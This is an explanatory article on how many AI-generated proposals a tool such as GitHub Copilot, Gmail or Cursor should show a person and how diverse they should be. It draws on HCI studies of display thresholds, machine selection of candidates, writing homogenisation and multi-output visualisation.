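# How many AI proposals to show a person, and how different they should be

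## How AI tools put proposals before a person

Many AI tools, such as code assistants, email programs and route planners, suggest several possible answers, and a person accepts one, changes it or rejects them all. The designer of such a tool has to decide how many suggestions to show and how different they should be. This question belongs mainly to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, but the psychology of choice and statistics are also relevant.

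A programmer might ask a code assistant for a login function, the part of a website that checks who a visitor is. The assistant could answer with a single block of code that checks a password. It could instead show a panel of ten blocks, nearly all of which check a password in the same way with different variable names. Or it could offer three designs: a password check, a link emailed to the visitor, and a sign-in through an account the visitor already has elsewhere. The single block takes a minute to read, and the programmer can accept or reject it. The ten blocks take perhaps ten times as long to read, and she ends up with much the same function whichever she picks. The three designs also take some time to read, but they give her a choice she may not have known she had, between options with different security risks and inconveniences for visitors.

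### The terms

A *proposal* is one candidate answer, action, text or piece of code that an AI offers a person to accept, edit or reject. The *proposal set* is all the proposals a person sees for one decision, and the *set size*, k, is the number of proposals in it. The set sizes in the login example are 1, 10 and 3. *Set diversity* is how much the proposals differ in ways that matter to the decision, so differences in wording alone don't count. The panel of ten is a large set with very little diversity, because most of its proposals are *near-duplicates*, which differ in form but would lead to practically the same outcome.

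Proposals that look alike can also behave differently. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. One plausible program accepts "aa_bb_cc", while another accepts only one underscore, as in "aa_bb". A programmer skimming the two could easily think they do the same thing, but one of them is wrong. Whether two proposals are near-duplicates depends on what they do, which a reader often cannot see at a glance.

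That is one source of *comparison cost*, the time and attention a person spends reading proposals and telling them apart. Near-duplicates waste that time and attention, because the person has to read them to find out that there is nothing to decide.

*Pre-selection* is the AI's narrowing of everything it could propose to the set that the person sees. It happens at every set size but is most severe at k = 1, where the AI picks one login function from thousands of possible ones. The *fallback* is what happens if the person rejects every proposal. In a code editor it is mild, because the programmer just presses a key and writes the function herself. Other tools might produce a new set, take a default action or leave the person with nothing, and a poor set does more damage when the fallback is bad.

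When a tool shows its proposals matters as well as how many it shows. Some tools show all of them at once, which makes them easy to compare side by side. Others show one and reveal the alternatives only when the person presses a key or button, so someone who never presses it sees only one proposal. Still others show proposals one at a time, and the person must accept or dismiss each before seeing the next. They then compare the current proposal with their memory of earlier ones and a guess about later ones.

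### What current products show

GitHub Copilot, a code assistant, has used all three arrangements. In the editor VS Code, it shows one suggestion at the cursor in dimmed "ghost text". According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the programmer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or accept only the next word or line. Another suggestion may appear as she keeps typing. If Copilot has alternatives for the same spot, she can hover over the text and step through them with "next" and "previous" controls.

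Programmers can also ask for a larger set of proposals. GitHub tells those who dislike Copilot's initial suggestions to press a shortcut that opens a new tab with several more, and closing the tab rejects them all. Fakhoury and colleagues put the maximum at ten, and they note that users often have to review and reject the suggestions in order and can overlook subtle bugs as they do. According to Microsoft's *Code completion with GitHub Copilot*, having several suggestions lets the programmer quickly evaluate multiple approaches to one problem. But the tab never became the main way of working. A user, Balastrong, pointed out that the VS Code documentation left it out, and was told that it was "an early user model" and that the documentation was directing people to Copilot's other features. Microsoft's page on inline suggestions still leaves it out, while GitHub's instructions for VS Code and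 the JetBrains editors keep it. So in 2026 the tools normally show one proposal and offer alternatives on request.

Email tools settled early on a small set of proposals. In 2017 Google added Smart Reply to Gmail, with three quick responses to each message. *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) explains that people sometimes want more than "Sounds good to me!", so Google introduced longer replies written by its Gemini model. nextpit's *Up to three AI-suggested replies in Gmail* says that Gmail offers up to three of these replies, each with its own heading and body, which the user can preview before inserting and edit before sending. The number stayed at three while the replies grew from a phrase to a whole message, so there is more to read. The headings and preview are presumably there to limit that reading. In January 2026 Google moved on to Suggested Replies,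 which imitate the user's style, as The Decoder's *Google brings Gemini AI to Gmail* reports. They appear at the bottom of an email thread, and Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* says that personal accounts without a paid plan can use them only in English and in the United States.

Image generators made grids of pictures familiar. Midjourney, for example, answered a prompt with four. Map apps similarly offer several routes, and *Designing Great ML Experiences*, a WWDC Notes page on a 2019 Apple talk, uses routes as its example of offering people several options. This works for pictures and routes because a person can take in several of them almost at a glance, which isn't possible with four versions of a program.

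The largest proposals come from coding agents, AI systems that carry out a whole programming task on their own, often across many files. Version 2.0 of the code editor Cursor, released in October 2025, let a programmer run up to eight agents in parallel on a single prompt. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* describes how each agent worked in its own copy of the code, so they could not overwrite one another's work. Agents could also draw up several plans for the programmer to review before any of them wrote code. In the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a staff member used the term "best-of-N" for giving several models the same prompt, after which the user compares the results and applies the one she prefers.

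The users in that thread were mostly unimpressed. One wrote that every extra agent added a whole review session per message, and that he would rather spend the time improving his instructions. Another found it hard to compare the code and wanted to try a running version of each result. A talk at the AI Engineer conference in Europe in 2026 describes such previews of rival interfaces as part of Cursor's original best-of-N workflow. The staff member conceded that the feature had a narrow use. But the first user did value several agents when he wanted to understand some code or find bugs in it, because three or four accounts from different models helped him more than one. A handful of forum posts can't show how common these experiences are, but they suggest that the same number of proposals can be a burden when a person must pick one and a help when she can use them all.

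Another user, in *Cursor 2.0.x*, asked why anyone would run the same model several times on one prompt, since the results would presumably be very similar. Staff replied that the model's approaches to hard or visual tasks can differ a lot. How much they differ depends on mode collapse, a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time.

Cursor has since made rival attempts harder to get. Version 3.0, from early April 2026, replaced the editor's old best-of-N selection with a typed command, /best-of-n. Cursor's *Worktrees* explains that the programmer names the models, each works in a separate copy of the code, and nothing enters her main code until she picks a winner. According to Cursor's announcement, a further agent comments on the results to help her pick. Staff confirmed in *Availability of worktree and best-of-n in Agents Window* that the command did not work in the new Agents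 Window, which is for running many agents. It still did not work there that summer, when the user zhaoxi2000 asked in *Why do I miss 'multi-models' toggle?* where the old switch had gone. Staff answered that the switch now appeared only for new agents in the cloud.

SpaceX, which had bought Cursor's maker in August, renamed Cursor to Grok Build on November 30, 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product keeps its agent harness, the software that runs the models as agents. The Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the core experience stays the same for existing users, so /best-of-n has probably survived. SpaceX instead put its effort into rewriting the Agents Window to support dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. Parallel agents are now the centre of the product, and programmers have to explicitly request competing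 answers to a single prompt.

### What designers recommend

Apple, Google and Microsoft have published human-AI interaction guidelines that include advice on how to present proposals. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the three companies' guidelines and gives "Multiple Options" its own category. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews them alongside the international standards.

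AI Open Guidelines, an online collection of such advice, has a section with the same name. It recommends that designers generally avoid too many options, prefer diverse ones, make them easy to distinguish and put the most likely first. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because it doesn't define "too many" with a number and because the preference for diversity can conflict with ranking by likelihood. For example, if the three most likely login functions are all password checks, showing the top three produces near-duplicates, while showing three different designs requires skipping more likely proposals.

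### Cheap candidates and scarce attention

These questions predate language models, but language models have made proposals much easier to produce. A tool can now easily write ten more versions of a function, while a person still reads the tenth about as slowly as the first.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a Faros AI report on more than 10,000 software developers in 1,255 teams. Adoption of generative AI went together with 98% more merged pull requests, which are batches of changes that colleagues check before they enter the shared code. Time spent on that checking rose by 91%, and defects per developer rose by 9%. These figures are correlations, and they cover the total flow of work, not the number of rival proposals anyone saw for one decision. Still, they show that the strain falls on checking. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX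 Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, likewise sees verification becoming the biggest bottleneck as agents run in parallel.

Díaz and colleagues explain the pattern with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If writing code takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If writing and checking each take half the time, even instant writing can only double the team's pace, because the checking still has to be done. A tool that uses its speed to show the same reviewer more proposals makes the checking take longer.

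### What counts as a better result

Studies of proposal sets measure four things: the quality of the person's choice, the time they spend, their satisfaction and their control over the outcome. A design can do well on one measure and badly on another. Quality means whether the person ends up with correct code, a suitable reply or the right diagnosis. Satisfaction covers how they feel about the result and the work of reaching it. The control people report can differ from the control they actually have.

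Using one of these in place of another is risky. Díaz and colleagues cite a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own code when they used AI, but believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools in that trial have long been overtaken, but asking people whether a set of proposals saved them time is still no substitute for timing their work.

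Fakhoury and colleagues measured correctness, time and mental load together for TiCoder, a tool that spares the programmer some of the work of comparing programs. TiCoder generates candidate programs and small tests, and runs every test on every program. It then asks the programmer about behaviour, for example whether "aa_bb_cc" should count as a match, and discards the programs that don't match her answer. To choose the question, it counts how many programs pass and fail each test, and divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits ten programs eight to two scores 0.25. One that splits them five to five scores 1, and TiCoder asks about it first because either answer removes half the candidates. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were more likely to judge the AI's code correctly and reported less mental load. The sample is small, but the design shows that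 a tool can generate many proposals without making anyone read them all.

In *The Effect of Multiple Replies for Natural Language Generation Chatbots*, Chen (2022) found little research on when several outputs serve people better than one, and offered designers a decision model instead. Much of the disagreement since then is about which of the four measures should count most.

Some argue that the tool should do the sorting and show the person one good proposal to check. Others would show many, because a larger set is more likely to contain what the person wants, including things she could not have asked for. A third group would show a few proposals that differ, so that each one the person reads adds a real alternative. A fourth group would vary the number with the uncertainty, showing one proposal when the answer is clear and more when several answers are still plausible.

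## The case for showing one proposal

People who favour showing a single proposal make two arguments. The first is that every further proposal takes the programmer time to read, and she uses only one in the end. The second is that if the AI ranks its own proposals more accurately than she can, asking her to choose among them makes the result worse, even if reading them takes no time.

Suppose an assistant's top-ranked login function is right 80% of the time, and its top three include a right one 95% of the time. A programmer who sees all three does better than the assistant's first pick only if she chooses a right one more than 84% of the time when there is one (0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84). If she does so 75% of the time, she ends up with a working function only 71% of the time, after reading three functions instead of one. So the case for showing one proposal depends on whether the assistant or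 the programmer is better at telling good candidates from bad ones, which varies a lot from task to task.

### When even one suggestion is too many

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar et al., 2023) turns the argument about reading time into a formula for when GitHub Copilot should show a suggestion and when it should show nothing. The paper uses data from 535 programmers to compare the time a programmer can expect to spend in each case.

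If the tool shows nothing, she writes the code herself, which takes time W. If it shows a suggestion, she waits for it (L) and checks it (V). With probability P she accepts it and then spends time E on editing. Otherwise she rejects it and writes the code anyway. In the simplest version, where a rejected suggestion leaves her writing speed unchanged, her expected time is

L + V + P·E + (1 − P)·W.

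Showing the suggestion pays off when this is less than W, which simplifies to

P > (L + V) / (W − E).

The right-hand side is the threshold, P*. Suppose a programmer takes 60 seconds to write a function herself, or 10 seconds to tidy up a suggestion she has accepted. If she spends one second waiting for the suggestion and nine checking it, the threshold is (1 + 9)/(60 − 10), or 20%. The tool should therefore show the suggestion only if she has more than a 20% chance of accepting it.

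The same arithmetic applies to a second proposal shown beside the first. Checking it takes another nine seconds, so it has to raise the chance that she accepts something by at least 9/50, or 18 percentage points. If she would accept the first proposal 70% of the time, she has to accept the second in at least 60% of the remaining cases. She will accept a near-duplicate of the first in almost none of them.

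The checking time is probably longer than it looks, because a suggestion also interrupts the person. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Dimmed text at the cursor is surely less disruptive. But if an interruption takes even one minute to recover from and the suggestion can save only 50 seconds, the threshold rises above 100% and the tool should never show the suggestion.

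Timing matters for the same reason. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the delay before each suggestion based on the developer's state and earlier responses. The adjustment is meant to reduce "blind rejections", in which a developer dismisses a suggestion without reading it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reports that feedback-driven delays of this kind raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6% over two months.

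The 2023 rule, which is no longer used, relied on separate models to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion and to hide those unlikely to be accepted. Copilot adopted a minimal version of the rule, but it already had a simple filter before that. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

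Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to show nothing when acceptance is too unlikely. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version, the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing one only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions removed were ones they would have rejected.

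GitHub also reduced the number of Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the programmer's next change, after developers complained that there were too many. The May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer, and acceptance rose 23.2%. The November release showed another 24.5% fewer, and acceptance rose 26.5%. By the same calculation, the number of accepted suggestions held steady in May and fell by 4 or 5% in November, so the second cut may have removed a few that people wanted. Some developers had asked for a more assertive tool, and GitHub concluded that there was no universal preference.

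Acceptance is also a risky target. Mozannar and colleagues warned that maximising it will push a tool towards short suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists accepted-and-retained characters among its measures, so suggestions that the programmer accepts and then deletes don't count towards that measure.

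### Generating many and showing the winner

In the strongest current form of the case for showing one proposal, the AI generates many candidates, a test or another AI model picks the best, and the person sees only that one. She gets the benefit of a large pool but has to read only one answer.

*FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) measured how much such a choice can gain, using 100 programming tasks with about eight recorded attempts at each, all by the same coding model. Picking an attempt at random solves 54.9 tasks on average. A judge model solved 74 by reading the task and the recent text of each attempt and estimating whether the code would pass hidden tests. A perfect selector would solve 100, because the test included only tasks with both passing and failing attempts. This restriction makes selection look more valuable than it would be in ordinary work, where many tasks are solved on every attempt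 or on none. Still, the judge closed 42% of the gap between random and perfect selection with only 8 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the code had 480 billion.

Judges do better when they can run the code as well as read about it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Of the five attempts at each task, all passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice mattered on only 36. A judge that scored the written record of each attempt picked a passing one on 24 of these. It had trouble telling the attempts apart, and 77% of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

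Sun and colleagues' system, built on the same model, succeeded on 30 of the 36. It first works out from the task statement what a correct result must satisfy, without looking at the attempt, so a weak attempt can't lower the standard. It then runs checks on the files the attempt produced and ranks the attempts by how well the evidence supports them. Over all 89 tasks it scored 80, against 74 for the text-reading judge and a maximum possible score of 86. However, the scoring gives credit if any of the attempts tied for first place passes. A tool that shows a single winner has to break the tie, and would sometimes choose an attempt that fails.

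This kind of checking is slow. When Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to an agent while it worked, the agent took about ten times as long. In the display rule, machine selection reduces V, the person's checking time, but increases L, the wait. That tradeoff is good for a coding agent that runs in the background while the programmer does something else, but it is useless for a suggestion that has to appear as she types.

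Cursor added machine selection in version 2.2, released in December 2025. Once all the parallel agents had finished, a judge compared their results, marked one as the best and explained why. Users could still inspect the other results. Staff said on Cursor's forum that the judge explored the code to confirm that each solution was correct, but did not specifically optimise for style, size, architecture or cost. They added that "best" could be a little subjective. One user preferred to have a strong model combine the best parts of two or three answers. Another never ran several agents and always chose the best model, and so got only one proposal.

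Cursor 3.0 kept the judge as the agent that comments on the results of /best-of-n. In the forum thread */best-of-n does not run parallel model worktrees*, one user wrote that the command was no replacement for the old switch, which he had used every day to get several solutions to a prompt, for example for user interfaces. Staff replied that they had removed the switch from the local editor on purpose and had no timeline for restoring it.

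### Tests and unstated aims

It is probably not a coincidence that this user worked on interfaces, since machine selection works best where a program can check whether an answer is right. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading agents that operate ordinary software. On 120 tasks, prewritten checks that read the application's exact state agreed with human graders 113 times, while an AI judge that worked from the agent's record agreed 95 times.

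Even then, a passed test proves less than a failed one. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of contest programs to search for inputs that break them. Training raised its accept-or-reject accuracy from 71% to 87%. A valid input that breaks a program proves the program is wrong, but when the judge finds none, the search may have missed one.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, the task was to write a fast routine that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. One attempt used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. It passed the benchmark, which tested correctness on only one fixed random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the routine returned a wrong eigenvector. A programmer shown only this attempt, with a note that it had passed the benchmark, would have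 had little reason to look further.

A stricter judge can also reject more correct programs. When Deng and colleagues penalised their judge for accepting faulty programs, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81% on hard problems, but the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 77% to 63%. This may not matter with a large pool, because another correct program may survive, but if the judge rejects the only correct candidate, the person never sees it.

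The argument weakens further when the right answer depends on aims the person hasn't stated. A test can show that a login function accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, but not whether the site's visitors would be better off with an emailed link instead of a password. If the programmer hasn't said which they want, the judge has to guess, even with a more accurate test.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some had bugs that the tests missed, while others broke the project's conventions or were badly written. The models dated from mid-2024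 to late 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these problems, so the share may well be lower today. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that these projects had merged, which I find more telling. If people who know a project well disagree this often about what belongs in it, an automated judge has no single standard to match.

Machine selection may leave a person with only one proposal, but other studies of code review also suggest that she still needs to read it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 306 pull requests and lists ambiguous requirements among the reasons developers rejected agents' fixes, though 17.3% of the requests had gone inactive. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers looked at changes that had passed automated checks and rated how willing they were to accept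 them without asking for an explanation. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one and 21 rated it higher.

### How a suggestion shapes the result

The main criticism of showing one proposal is that it changes what people produce. The display rule can't account for this change because it measures only time and treats an accepted suggestion as equivalent to whatever the person would have written.

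Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people write 1,308 captions for pictures on a phone keyboard. The keyboard showed three predicted words all the time, only when its confidence in them was high, or never. For every caption, including those written without suggestions, Arnold and colleagues counted the words the keyboard would not have predicted. Captions averaged 6.7 such words without suggestions and 5.6 with constant suggestions. With suggestions, for example, people wrote "man" where they might otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player".

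Hiding the less confident predictions barely helped. Captions written this way had 5.8 unpredictable words, although Arnold and colleagues had set the threshold to hide suggestions about half the time. So a tool that follows the display rule, and shows suggestions only when its confidence is fairly high, can still make writing more uniform. People liked the suggestions, though. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one that never did 20 times.

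The keyboard showed three words at a time, so this is only indirect evidence about single proposals. It also suggests that showing more of a model's most likely guesses would not solve the problem. Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, studied a case closer to single proposals. They asked 12 computer science students to define parts of Java programs and invent names for them. Each student worked once with Copilot on, once with Copilot's suggestions visible but usable only by typing them out, and once without Copilot.

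One part was an interface for reading and writing data. The four students who named it without Copilot chose Datum, GetAndSet, Manipulator and QueryData. All eight who saw Copilot's suggestions called it DataSource. Across all the names, Copilot reduced entropy, a measure of unpredictability, by 1.04 bits. A one-bit reduction is equivalent to halving the number of equally likely names. When students had to type the suggestion themselves, the reduction was still 0.90 bits, so most of the effect came from seeing the name rather than from the convenience of accepting it with a key.

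Whether this is bad depends on the name. For a character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot chose Movable, which is decent but leaves out the one-square limit. Without Copilot, the names ranged from Move, which is worse, to TakesSingleStep, which is better. DataSource is arguably better than all four of the students' own names. The sample is tiny, and both studies used models far weaker than today's; the caption model could not take the pictures as input.

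As defenders of the single proposal point out, the person can still edit it, reject it or ask for alternatives. No one in the caption study accepted every suggestion. But people use this freedom less than they might. Students in the naming study changed their own first choice 26% of the time, and Copilot's suggestion only 11% of the time. Three of them thought they could have improved on Copilot's names, but "it just wasn't worth the effort". Keeping a weak name is a sensible way to save time on a throwaway script, but in a widely used library it can confuse thousands of other programmers.

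Asking for alternatives works best for someone who already suspects there is a better one. A programmer who wants users to log in through an emailed link will notice that the assistant has proposed a password check, and can ask for the link instead. If she has never heard of logging in by email, the password check looks like a complete answer, and she has no reason to press the key that shows another proposal.

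## The case for showing many proposals

The programmer who has never heard of logging in by email might well choose it from a list. Supporters of showing many proposals think her situation is common, because people often learn what they want by seeing what is possible. A tool that returns only one answer to a request skips that step.

*Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model helping with creative writing should lay out a range of stories before the writer starts polishing one. If a writer asks a chatbot for a story about a rabbit, the chatbot has to choose a setting, a plot and a personality. She may dislike the adventurous rabbit she gets and ask for a shy one. From then on she revises stories about shy rabbits, and it may never occur to her to change the setting or make the rabbit the villain. Design researchers use the term "fixation" for settling on an early idea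 and polishing it without looking at others.

Another argument is that a short list hides choices the AI has already made. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) points out that people can correct a choice only if they notice it, and that they easily overlook anything that never varies. Glassman once searched for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, and Google showed her two answers, one ten times the other. She opened both pages and found that one dose applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect, a distinction she hadn't known to ask about. Either answer alone would have looked complete. A large set of near-duplicates has the same problem, since a programmer who sees ten password checks can't tell from them that other login methods were possible.

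Supporters accept that dozens of proposals can swamp a reader. Their answer is to improve the display instead of shortening the list.

### Aligning outputs and marking differences

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built displays for tens to hundreds of outputs. The displays keep all the text on screen because people the researchers interviewed had found that automatic measures missed what mattered to them. One view highlights phrases that recur across outputs, and another highlights the five words that most distinguish each output from the rest.

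Their main technique finds sentences that serve the same purpose in different outputs. To compare two sentences, it counts the words in each that also appear in the other, then divides by the combined length of the two sentences. "Thank you for your time" and "Thank you for considering my request" share three words, so they score (3 + 3)/(5 + 6), or about 0.55. The program groups sentences that score high enough and appear at similar points in their outputs, such as the closing lines of two emails. One layout shows the full outputs in a grid, with each group in its own colour. A second lists each group's sentences one under another and greys out words repeated from the line above.

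In one of the paper's eight case studies, an academic used both layouts to have a model make his outline of a paper section clearer and more concise. In the grid, he looked at about five outputs for each of several versions of his prompt, and could tell from the colours whether the model could do the task. In the second layout, which he called "shopping cart" mode, he could pick the best version of each sentence and assemble an outline better than any single output. He had been wary of reading so many outputs, but concluded "the more the better". A lawyer who tried the second layout on trademark disputes was less happy with it, because she needed to see each sentence in context.

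Gero and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with 24 graduate students. With nine rewrites of an email, the new displays made no significant difference to how long the students took or how willing they were to send the result. With 50 pieces of study advice, 25 from each of two models, the students found more differences between the models using the new displays than they did with a plain list. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes versus 8.8, so the extra time may explain some of the gain. Both displays held the same outputs, so the experiment supports better displays for large sets but didn't test whether a large set is better than a small one.

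### Placing outputs along dimensions

Suh and colleagues' system, Luminate, organises outputs by their content. It first has a language model list the dimensions of a request, such as genre and setting, with several possible values for each. It then picks one value at random for each dimension, has the model write a story that fits them, and repeats this for each additional story.

The paper follows an invented children's author, Chris, who types "write a story about a rabbit". Thirty stories appear as dots. As he zooms in, the dots turn into titles, then keywords, then summaries, and finally full texts. He notices the title "Mystery Rabbit" and learns from the summary that a squirrel is the hero and the rabbit may be the villain, which he hadn't considered. He requests more like it and gets five. Then he sorts the stories by genre and by setting, finds some that take place underwater, and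 bookmarks one. Finally, he filters out everything he hasn't bookmarked and builds his own story from what remains, having read very few of the stories in full.

Real users were selective too. Fourteen professional writers worked for 25 minutes with Luminate, which gave 40 responses to each prompt. On average, they entered 4.3 prompts, enough for about 170 responses, and looked at 14. Several found 40 responses overwhelming, but ten of the fourteen preferred Luminate to ChatGPT for creative writing. The writers used the button for arranging responses by dimension only 1.8 times on average, and some never used it, so much of the appeal may have come from having many stories to browse.

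Even 40 proposals are a tiny sample of what is possible. The study allowed up to five dimensions with eight values each and three with five levels, which makes about four million combinations (8⁵ × 5³). Writers therefore still see very few of the possible combinations, although if they can see the dimensions, they can ask for a combination that wasn't shown. The model also chooses the dimensions, and it doesn't always choose well. For a question about what the world thinks of Peruvian food, it offered gender. Writers can add their own dimensions, but only if they think of them.

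### What a display can hide

Glassman and colleagues worry about this kind of display. A reader can't see a dot's text without opening it, and the label on a cluster of dots gives one shared feature chosen by the software. She would have to open many dots to discover that the grouping doesn't account for something she cares about.

*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph that merges many outputs. Each output is a path that splits from the others where its wording differs and rejoins them where it matches. Crowdworkers who used the graph to judge which of two sets was more varied were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who used a plain list. The list was better for details, by about 6 points on questions about one set, such as which name came up most often, and by 10 points on finding specific differences between two sets. Since choosing a proposal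 usually depends on its details, an overview is probably most useful for deciding which ones to read.

Two other successors are more useful to people who study models than to people who need an answer. *Evalet* (2025) breaks outputs into fragments and maps them by function, while *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) summarises the patterns of content, expression and structure that recur in a model's outputs.

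Highlighting can also mislead, because it marks what is unusual and leaves the programmer to work out what is wrong. *Navigating Complexity in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2023) presents a prototype that displays five programs for the same task and gives brighter colours to characters that fewer of the other programs share. In the paper's example, the programs find the largest number in a list, and a harmless comment at the end of the fifth gets a bright colour. The fifth program also starts from a maximum of 0, a bug that makes it return 0 for any list of negative numbers.

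### How programmers used Copilot's panel

Copilot's panel of up to ten suggestions had no such aids, but programmers still found several uses for it. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers at work. The programmers opened the panel when they were unsure how to proceed, but rarely when they already knew what to write, because it would have interrupted them. Three preferred it to inline suggestions in all cases.

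Some programmers used the panel as its designers intended, to choose one suggestion from several. Others took only the parts they needed. One had forgotten how to declare a hash map (a table of keys and values) in Java and copied that line from a longer suggestion. Another combined pieces of different suggestions. Several used the panel instead of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, to look up functions. One of them said he could now use an unfamiliar library effectively, though he understood it no better.

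These uses weaken the quantitative argument for showing one proposal, which assumes that the programmer gets nothing from a proposal she doesn't accept. If she learns a function's name from the second proposal and borrows a line from the fourth without accepting either, both may have been worth reading.

But five of the 20 complained that the separate window added to their mental load. One of them spent a long time trying to tell the suggestions apart and wished the panel would highlight the differences, much as Treude's prototype later did. Others assumed that the top suggestion must be the best. One read it closely and skimmed the rest, so having ten suggestions made little difference to him.

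### When repetition is evidence

Programmers also read repetition across suggestions as a sign of confidence. One programmer was using Python's networking library, socket, for the first time. He accepted the first suggestion because several others called the same method, reasoning that "Copilot has seen this pattern enough". Users of HiLDe, a later code assistant built for research, also took repetition as a sign that the code was correct.

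Repeated outputs carry information about the model. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) treats each response as a draw from a probability distribution, and more draws give a better picture of that distribution. A journalist in one of Gero and colleagues' case studies found that her prompt failed once in 50 outputs, and a failure would break the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate is 2%, five outputs will contain no failures about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and even 50 will contain none about 36% of the time.

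However, the distribution may reflect habit more than knowledge. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it kept returning Zeus, even at settings that make outputs more random. Hera is also a correct answer, and the model's failure to name her isn't evidence otherwise. Models also name invented characters "Elara" remarkably often, although that request has no correct answer.

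So repetition can be evidence of correctness only if the question has few right answers. The outputs must also have been free to differ, because a low-randomness setting or a misleading comment in the surrounding code can make them agree by itself. And the display has to show how often each output occurred. Barke and colleagues describe the panel's suggestions as unique. If a tool merges nine identical drafts into one entry, a rare alternative beside it looks just as common.

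The most important condition for trusting agreement among suggestions is that the model's consistent answers are usually right for that kind of question. Suppose a programmer asks 100 questions about software libraries. On 70 of them the model nearly always gives the right method, on 10 it nearly always gives the same outdated one, and on 20 its suggestions vary widely. If she trusts the answer whenever the suggestions agree, she trusts it 80 times and is right 70 times, or 87.5%. Comparing suggestions helps her spot the 20 questions on which the model was guessing. A hundred more suggestions per question would not raise that percentage, because the model would keep repeating the outdated method too. If a library has just changed, the model might be consistently right on 10 questions and consistently outdated on 40, and the answers she trusts would be right only 20% of the time.

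To do better, she needs evidence from somewhere else, such as running the code or reading the documentation, as some of the programmers in Barke and colleagues' study did. But sources that seem separate can share an error. When Glassman looked up how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age, two boxes on Google's results page gave the same surprisingly high percentages. Both sets of figures came from a single web page and covered only women who had used assisted reproduction.

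### Whether busy people would use such displays

One fair objection is that the people in these studies were few, motivated and unhurried. The writers who tried Luminate received $40 for an 80-minute session that included 25 minutes of training. Fifteen of the 20 Copilot users came from academia, and Gero and colleagues found their case-study participants through professional contacts. Someone with a full inbox is unlikely to look through 40 possible replies, and experiments have found that longer lists of suggestions slow people down. The crowdworkers in Reif and colleagues' study were more like ordinary, hurried users. In the test on understanding a single set, 18 of 44 did not complete the task with both displays, some because they ran out of time.

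Supporters reply that people need time to get used to such tools. Suh and colleagues let eight of their writers use Luminate freely for about two weeks, and all eight still preferred it for brainstorming and creative tasks. One, who called himself a slow learner, began to find it useful after a week. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the eight had accepted an invitation to continue and some were already keen. Gero and colleagues found that several people who expected many outputs to be overwhelming changed their minds once they saw them. The lawyer still thought ten was about right.

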